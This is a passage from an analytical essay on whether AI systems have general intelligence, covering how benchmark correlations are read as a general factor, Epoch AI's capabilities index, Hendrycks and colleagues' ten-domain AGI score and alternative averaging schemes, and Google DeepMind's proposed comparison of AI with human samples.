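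Their argument starts from the assumption that people have general intelligence, according to the extracts in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026). They set aside the view that nobody does as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". They argue that people have general intelligence to different degrees and that no person passes every test, so we shouldn't require AI to do so. They also criticise sceptics who, after each success, predict that AI will fail at something slightly harder.

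Chen and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult levels of positive evidence, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral problems in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first two. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces some of their evidence, including a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual people for people.

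The comparison with people is a strong reply to the existence claim, for the same reason that losing to a chimpanzee doesn't make students unintelligent. But it only removes an objection, so the case for general intelligence still depends on the positive evidence. The Turing test is the weakest part of that evidence, because it tests how human a machine seems. Legg and Hutter mention a woman who failed a restricted version of the test because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare.

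The olympiad medals are better evidence, but they may show less about an AI than about a person, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. In the month the comment appeared, leading chatbots were failing the car wash question. Chen and colleagues could fairly answer that many people fail it too, and that their own standard requires broad competence at several levels, which is much more than winning a medal requires.

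Published replies have mostly criticized the question Chen and colleagues ask. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post from the same week, finds faults in the details but objects more to the question. It says they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which often carries extra requirements, such as OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most valuable work. An AI could be intelligent across a wide range of subjects and still not meet that standard.

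Goldfeder and colleagues cite the *Nature* comment as an example of the confusion that the term AGI causes. They also disagree with it, arguing that skill with language isn't enough for intelligence. They bring up a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, think that many qualities we associate with human thinking aren't essential to general intelligence.

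### Which disagreements are about words?

If we ban the word "general" and see what LeCun and Hassabis still dispute, much of their original quarrel disappears. Both accept that finite minds specialise, that computers play better chess than people, and that people can learn a wide range of things. LeCun reserves "general" for something that no finite system could have, while Hassabis uses it for what brains could learn in principle, and no experiment could show which use is correct.

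They still disagree about how far human learning reaches. Goldfeder and colleagues say people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle, while Hassabis points to science and aircraft as achievements of brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is partly a question of fact, but the answer also depends on how broadly one describes those tasks and what counts as doing well.

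Whether AGI has arrived is likewise partly a question of definition. Chen and colleagues could say it has and LeCun could say it hasn't, even if they agreed about every test score. Whether a machine has to make coffee to count as AGI also depends on the definition, but a test can show if a particular robot is able to make it.

Several disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. LeCun told the podcast that people who expected AGI in a year or two were "completely delusional", and that language models won't reach it because the real world is too complicated to turn into tokens. That is a prediction about what such models will be able to do, and it has held up badly for mathematics and programming, though it is harder to judge for physical work. It is also a factual question whether specialists beat general systems that use the same amount of computing, and how quickly a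 given AI can learn an unfamiliar job.

Choosing the weights is a third kind of problem. People who agree on definitions and have measured everything can still disagree about how much chess, conversation and coffee should count, because that depends on what they want from an intelligent system. Nothing in mathematics or computer science settles it for everyone.

How much the choice of weights matters depends on how strongly abilities correlate across AI systems. If systems that are better at one kind of task are nearly always better at the others, most reasonable weights will rank them in the same order. Otherwise, the weights can determine which system looks most intelligent.

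## Whether AI test scores share one general factor

Human abilities correlate strongly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, influenced all the scores. Later researchers found the same pattern across many countries and sets of tests. A person's *g* also helps predict their education, job performance and health (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

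The same pattern exists among AI models, but it is weak evidence that they have general intelligence in the sense of a single capacity.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose many people take *K* tests. A researcher first rescales each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance divided by *K* is its share of the total variance in the scores.

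If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the best weights are equal and

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%, of the variance in scores. For that share to reach 90%, each correlation would have to be 0.875. In people's test scores, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

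The share also depends on the number of tests. Ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5 give 55%, and five unrelated tests still give 20%. Factor analysis, a related method, is designed to exclude whatever is peculiar to each test, so in this simple case its share is *r*. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

Both methods describe how test-takers' scores differ, not how high the scores are. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test can't affect the factor. ARC-AGI-3 was close to this in March 2026, when the leading models all scored about 0.5% or less. AI test scores can therefore share a strong general factor even if every model fails at something people find easy.

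### Thomson's explanation without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate in this way even if no general ability exists. In a simple version of his argument, the mind has 100 small elements, such as pieces of knowledge and minor skills, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in another. Each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25 elements, half of what each one measures, so their correlation is about 0.5. With five such tests, the first component explains about 60% of the variance in scores, although only about three of the 100 elements are used in all five.

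The 60% alone can't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that would explain it. According to a third account, mutualism, separate abilities correlate because they help each other develop.

A model's failure on one test casts doubt on its successes on others if a single capacity lies behind all the scores and the test measures that capacity well. If the tests only share some elements, the failure is mainly evidence about the elements that the failed test uses.

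### Studies of AI models

Researchers can use the same methods on AI models by treating them as the test-takers. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly to remove near-copies. One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores on 12 tests. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Ilić and Gignac had first tried to group the tests by categories from human research, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but this didn't fit the data acceptably. They preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than reasoning about new problems.

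Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for creative work, including storytelling, and the factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor or component |
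|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Burnell and colleagues reported three factors rather than one in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, but they had data on only 29 AI models and their statistical model fitted poorly. The *ADELE technical blog* links such conflicting results to weaknesses in the data, including tests that don't cover the full range of abilities. It adds that AI and people may need different tests, just as children and adults do.

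Krakauer's 90% comes from tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. But he argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers build more specialised models. On four of the tests, the factor's share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones.

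The 64% figure is very weak evidence, because the first component would account for roughly 60% of the variation on average even if four models had random scores on four unrelated tests. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test, and he did not confirm a second factor in any of his larger samples.

The fall from 92% to 77% between the first two periods is better evidence. It is based on all five tests and seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the fall, because the models within a period came out close together. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six. Models released further apart tend to differ more in overall quality, which raises the correlations, so part of the fall may come from where he divided the periods.

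Krakauer also sees signs that models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he removed the general factor from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and their average was −0.24. But removing the first component tends to produce negative correlations even without a trade-off. If five tests are equally correlated, the remaining correlations are all −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

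The arithmetic doesn't explain why some of the remaining correlations were clearly positive. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). This suggests there may be two groups of abilities beneath the general factor, although 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Release dates, model size and similar tests

Mixing old and new models can create a strong correlation that exists in neither group. Here are four invented models:

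| | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Old model 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Old model 2 | 30 | 20 |
| New model 1 | 80 | 90 |
| New model 2 | 90 | 80 |

Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is about 0.95, because both new models are much better at both subjects. The correlation could be this high even if developers had improved mathematics and writing separately.

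Krakauer's data show a milder version of this effect. When he removed each test's average improvement over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain some of the pattern but not most of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests. It similarly warns that tests with results from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 tend to correlate more strongly with each other than tests that cover only a year or so of models do.

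Model size could also explain why scores correlate, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose makers kept only tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. By the formula above, this would lower the first component's share from about 66% to 51%, still within the usual range for people.

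Kearns concludes that earlier studies partly mistook the size of AI models for ability, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities. Allowing for complexity, this statistical model fit the data better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

But greater size may also give models a general ability. If a larger network reasons better about everything, controlling for size removes some of the ability the researcher wants to measure. Kearns's results show that size and the general factor are closely linked, but they can't show whether size raises one capacity or many separate ones.

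The benchmarks may also be too similar. Haznitrama and colleagues see the strong factor partly as a sign that many standard tests measure the same thing. Epoch AI's figures only partly support this, since correlations between subjects such as mathematics and coding were nearly as high as those within a subject. The results for creative work are also evidence against this explanation. But models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so even very different tests may draw on the same training data.

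Scores on less common tests can correlate only weakly with scores on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues used a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic reasoning test in which people complete a pattern. Models' scores on it correlated strongly with those on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87, from only six models) but hardly at all with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09). If larger samples confirm this, visual puzzles measure something mostly separate from the general factor.

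### Epoch AI's index and "Claudiness"

If one number captures most of the difference between models, it makes sense to estimate it, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Old and new models have often taken different tests, because a benchmark stops being useful once all the best models score close to 100%. The index links these tests through models that have taken more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced this approach, which resembles a method for comparing students who sat different exams.

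The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

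For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model at 140 on the index should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. The same ten-point gain therefore raises the score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, which is another reason not to treat the size of a raw score gap as the size of a gap in ability.

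The formula behind Epoch AI's index assumes that each model has a single capability, so the index can't be evidence that models have only one. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its field. It also says that a score has no meaning on its own and the scale has no maximum. The index can show that one model is ahead of another, but no score on it marks general intelligence.

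In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for further dimensions. The first component accounted for about half the variation. That is far less than Krakauer's 90%, but Epoch AI used many more tests, and the formula gives a lower share as tests are added. A second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at office work and operating a computer but relatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

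Epoch AI has described two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, and improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

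Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming and computer use didn't make its models equally good at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Claude models still did better on software tests than their general index would predict, and worse on mathematics. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though, the mathematics score was within a point of the general index, so the mathematics gap may be narrowing. If so, the cause could be extra work on mathematics or a general gain in reasoning, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

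If models' scores on a test unlike anything they had practised still rose in line with their general scores, this would favour the deep world. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training. It also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known tests an unrepresentative sample.

### Do the tests work alike for people and models?

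Even a very strong factor among models needn't be the same as the one among people. Suppose that two models and two people have these invented scores:

| | Mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 |
| Model B | 90 | 50 |
| Person A | 40 | 80 |
| Person B | 50 | 90 |

Of the two models, the one better at mathematics is also better at puzzles, so the correlation is 1. The same is true of the two people. But across all four test-takers, the correlation is about −0.88.

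In this example, model B ranks above model A, and person B above person A, under any positive weights. But the models score higher than the people only if mathematics counts for more than puzzles. High correlations among models therefore make it easier to rank models, but they don't determine how to compare models with people.

No single set of difficulties fits both groups either, because puzzles are harder than mathematics for the models but easier for the people. Before putting two groups on one scale, psychologists check for measurement invariance, which means that members with the same underlying ability have the same expected score on every test, whichever group they belong to. Epoch AI's index compares language models with one another, so adding people would require evidence that its difficulties and slopes also hold for them.

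In a small test of this, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten AI models and compared the results with those of 11 people. In one test, players search boxes for hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes they know are empty. People scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves, and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Unlike people, who mainly had trouble remembering, the models had trouble using information they had been given.

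The format of the test also affected people and models differently. In an earlier study, people solved about 81% of Raven's matrices shown as pictures, but they solved only about 44% of similar problems that Haznitrama and colleagues turned into strings of symbols. Models generally did better with text than with pictures, and the best ones matched or beat people on the text versions of all three tests.

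The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and for each model. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched one another. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative. This evidence is only suggestive because the study included so few people, and models from late 2026 may be more similar to people. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that one scale can measure both people and models.

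Score gaps can measure a model's distance from human-level intelligence only if models and people can be placed on the same scale. A 20-point gap between two models can at least be some evidence of their relative position on a common factor, but the same gap between a model and a person may reflect the choice of pictures or text as much as any difference in general ability.

### Measuring breadth instead of intelligence

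Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather stop trying to measure intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. Generality is the aim that a system should do many things well. Stability says that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism says that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only generality, which they define as

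generality = average of *f*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

where *f*(*t*) is the system's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and *Q* gives the probability of each task.

Their reason for rejecting realism is much like Thomson's. Scores can correlate because tasks have overlapping demands, so they think it is simpler not to assume an underlying intelligence as well. A realist can reply that a single capacity would explain why a system succeeds at tasks unlike any that testers have tried, whereas an average over familiar tasks gives little reason to expect that success. AI results so far don't show which view is right.

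Dhar and colleagues also argue that intelligence tests are poor guides to usefulness. They plotted models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 beside their results on LMArena, a site where users compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. Models that did better on ARC-AGI didn't necessarily do better on LMArena. The researchers take this to mean that the ARC-AGI puzzles fail to predict what people care about.

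When Dhar and colleagues compare ARC-AGI scores with user votes, they report no correlation coefficient, so it isn't clear how weak the relationship is. Users may also vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out, and a reasoning test doesn't need to predict that. The result is a reason not to choose a chatbot by ARC-AGI scores alone, but the puzzles could still measure a real ability that most conversations don't require.

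Dhar and colleagues' own measure has a different problem, because someone has to choose *Q*. They prove that testing a system on *n* independent tasks reduces the error in its estimated average by a factor of about √*n*, so 100 tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one. But they assume that testers draw the tasks at random from *Q*. If testers draw from some other set, adding tasks only makes the average for that set more precise. A thousand exam questions would be weak evidence of a system's breadth if *Q* also included housework and negotiation.

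Dhar and colleagues ask only for a sample of tasks that is diverse and representative at the time of the test, and they accept that it will change as people find new uses for AI. This is reasonable for an organisation that can sample its own work, but there is no agreed population of tasks for intelligence in general. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that a bigger benchmark can't solve this because people can use an ability such as mathematical reasoning in endlessly many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions covers all of it. He says that test designers in psychology therefore start from a clear definition of the ability and try to show that it causes the scores. That approach relies on the realism that Dhar and colleagues wanted to avoid.

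Dhar and colleagues also recognise that two systems may have the same average although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. To distinguish such systems, they add a second measure, also called generality, based on how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. On its own, this measure can give a weaker system a higher score. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond it counts as about 32 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. Testers would therefore have to consider it alongside a measure of how much the system can do.

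This second measure also needs a scale of difficulty, which Dhar and colleagues base on the resources a task requires. Those resources differ between people and machines. For example, people need more than machines do to multiply numbers, but fewer to walk across a room. Measuring breadth avoids the question of whether intelligence is a single thing, but researchers must still choose which tasks to include and whether to rate their difficulty for people or for machines. Some have made these choices by borrowing the categories of human intelligence tests.

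## An AGI score built from the categories of human intelligence tests

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues used such categories in *A Definition of AGI* to define AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI, and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which helped make Humanity's Last Exam. His co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the score.

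### Ten domains, ten points each

That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory after three psychologists, arranges abilities in three levels, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and several narrow abilities under each broad one. Psychologists arrived at these groups through a century of factor analysis. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember word lists better than their overall ability would predict, the two tests probably share a broad ability. Nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow CHC theory to some extent.

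Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100. They then divided each domain's points among narrower abilities and described tasks for each ability.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
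| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
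| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in two domains and zero for storing new memories. The storage tasks test whether a model remembers things like a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Users can get around this by putting everything relevant into the context window (the text a model can take in at once) or by attaching a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think the workarounds hide the missing ability and stop working when a task builds on weeks of experience.

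The definition describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system on the tasks using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals.

In August 2026, the website maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better in some domains. The three points GPT-5 lost in reasoning were for finding rules and adapting to feedback, and Hendrycks and colleagues put ARC-AGI puzzles in that domain. By late 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2, so they should earn some of those points. Newer models can't gain points in mathematics, because GPT-5 already had all 10. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath,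 a test of research-level problems, but on this definition its mathematics score would be the same as GPT-5's.

### Choosing the domains before seeing the failures

The main attraction of this design is that nobody chose the domains by looking for things AI does badly. Psychologists were measuring memory and reasoning long before language models existed. The ARC-AGI designers, by contrast, tested models before they settled on their puzzles and games.

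*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, credits the score with preventing a developer from passing by excelling in only a few favourable domains. Nor can anyone narrow the list of domains after seeing a system's results without openly revising the definition. The score also has a stopping point, which Kamradt's definition of AGI lacks. If a system gets 100%, the people who proposed the score are committed to calling it an AGI.

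But the theory's age shows only that the domains weren't chosen with language models in mind. As the review points out, Hendrycks and colleagues decided later how to adapt the tests to machines and weight them. By then, they already knew a good deal about what language models could do.

### Do human categories fit machines?

Factor analysis picks up only differences between test-takers, so it can't find an ability that everyone has to about the same degree. Practically every adult knows that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a sofa, so there is no reason to include this in an intelligence test for adults. Yet object permanence was among the weakest abilities in the 2026 study of AI profiles for workplace tasks. A list based on differences between people could therefore leave out basic abilities that all people share and a machine may lack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for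 this with questions about common sense and about whether events in a video are physically possible.

The boundaries between abilities may also differ in machines. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose the ability to use words but still do mathematics and play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. When Ilić and Gignac tried to group AI test scores by human categories, the categories didn't fit the data well.

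A defender can answer that the definition is about what a well-educated adult can do, so a list of human abilities is the right checklist however a machine works inside. Schools, for example, grade pupils by subject without assuming that each subject has its own part of the brain. This is a good answer as long as testers go through the whole checklist. If they test only a few tasks and assume that the rest of the domain will follow, they are relying on correlations found in people, which may not hold for machines.

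### How much do the weights matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, or fall to 49% if memory storage, speed and vision counted double instead.

Even equal weights depend on how the domains are counted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability in CHC theory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them would leave nine domains and give GPT-5 a score of 61%. Jolakoski and colleagues then reduce the ten domains to two, reasoning and acquired knowledge, to suit their mathematical model.

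*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory to measure generality, but gives half the weight to a single sensory and motor domain, so a system with no marks in that domain could score at most 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. The score is therefore good evidence of progress between the two models, but much weaker evidence of how much progress remains before AGI.

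### An average of 80 with two abilities missing

An AI that scores 100% in eight domains and 0% in the other two has an arithmetic mean of (8 × 100 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 80%. An AI that scores 80% in all ten domains has the same mean, although it has some ability in every domain.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The first AI gets 0%, while the second still gets 80%.

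Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each category along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the total still treats intelligence as a flat checklist, because 90% for processing speed adds nine points even if the system can't retain anything from one session to the next.

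Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises unevenness. It uses a family of averages,

*M*ₚ = (average of *s*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

where *s* is the score in each domain. With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati's final score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

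| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's final score | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published 57%.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since it scores zero on memory storage. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks, to keep the mean from being zero. With a floor of 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39%. Nobody can measure memory storage precisely enough to choose between those floors, so the 16% is largely a result of which floor was chosen.

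The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small gains in the worst domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage but is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, and its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were meant to be hard for AI. Fourati also applied the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, where a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 67%. None of those benchmarks tested remembering things from one day to the next, the weakness that lowered GPT-5's score, so a high score on them is little evidence about that weakness.

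The harsher averages also give implausible scores to some people. A deaf adult with full marks for everything that doesn't involve sound would get 0% for auditory processing and therefore a geometric mean of 0%, but nobody would conclude that she has no general intelligence. Her arithmetic mean would be higher, but she would still lose at least 12 points, ten for auditory processing and two for working memory tasks that depend on hearing. Being unable to form memories is arguably far more serious than being unable to hear. Neither average distinguishes between them, so someone has to decide separately which abilities are indispensable.

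### Profiles that predict success on new tasks

An evaluation can keep the profile without adding up a total score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each task demands, then work out what level of each demand a model can handle.

They use 18 scales that run from 0 to "5+", which covers level 5 and above. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. In one classic puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

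A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way, using written rules that human raters can also apply. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success rate fell on more demanding questions.

In their simplified example, a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. Averaging would hide this, since the model's levels add up to 9 and the required levels to only 5.

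Zhou and colleagues trained a program on the demand ratings to predict success on individual questions. It did better than programs that worked from the text without such ratings, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. This is evidence that their categories help to explain what machines get wrong, and the ten domains lack such evidence. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider not very informative about AI but which make up a fifth of the AGI score.

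The scale for the amount of material deals with a problem like the one in the Tower of Hanoi tests. Ten easy sums marked all-or-nothing are harder to get right than one, but they need no more mathematical ability. A test that doesn't account for this will underestimate the model's ability.

The 15 models are now old, and the scales cover only abilities that apply to language models, so they leave out hearing. The method might also predict success on the car wash question, which many models failed, because the question presumably makes low demands on most of the scales. The scales have no level marked as general intelligence, so they can't support the distance claim or the closing claim, and Zhou and colleagues make neither.

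### Google DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

The AGI score has no measured human baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which takes more than a university degree. Many graduates have forgotten calculus or couldn't describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council, which is one of the sample questions. If well-educated adults averaged 80%, GPT-5's score of 57% would be 71% of the human average.

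Google DeepMind's framework is meant to fill this gap. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that earlier efforts, including the AGI score, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They draw on neuroscience, cognitive science and psychological tests to list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The AGI score's ten domains don't include metacognition as a separate item.

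Testers would first run a system on many hidden tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system beats, without adding the ten results together.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would be.

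Testers using the framework must still choose how to combine many tasks into one result for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system with its built-in tools, because that is how people use it, but they accept that the same model may then seem more intelligent when it runs in better software. This could decide the result for memory, because a model that forgets everything from one day to the next could pass if its software stores good notes. Hendrycks and colleagues might call that a contortion.

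DeepMind's framework has not yet been used to measure the distance between AI and people, and its published profiles are of imaginary systems. When DeepMind announced the framework, it also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) describes these as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing.

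### What does "57% of AGI" mean?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the scores "concretely quantify" both AI's progress and the gap that remains before AGI.

A score of 57% means GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points on a particular checklist. It would show how close GPT-5 is to AGI only if each point represented a similar amount of progress. At the pace of improvement between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025), a model would earn the other 43 points by about the start of 2029. But 23 of those 43 points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4. Some of them may need a scientific advance, while others, such as moving a mouse quickly, may need only faster software. Fourati similarly argues that a system with a serious weakness in an essential ability has developed unevenly, rather than achieved a given fraction of AGI.

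The profile of scores is better evidence than the total score. The zero for memory storage covers a whole range of tasks that nearly everyone can do, in a category that psychologists had already identified in people. That fits the narrower claim that such gaps exist well, at least for GPT-5 without added software. But Chen, Belkin and their colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had arrived, don't think general intelligence requires an AI to have every human ability.

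A score of 100% would mean much more than a perfect score on grid puzzles, because it would show breadth and remove several of the best current reasons for denying that AI is general. But the review of AGI definitions distinguishes covering many domains from coping with new conditions, which the score doesn't require. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to handle the unfamiliar, as Chollet does, could accept the 100% and still want to see how the system learned the skills it tests.

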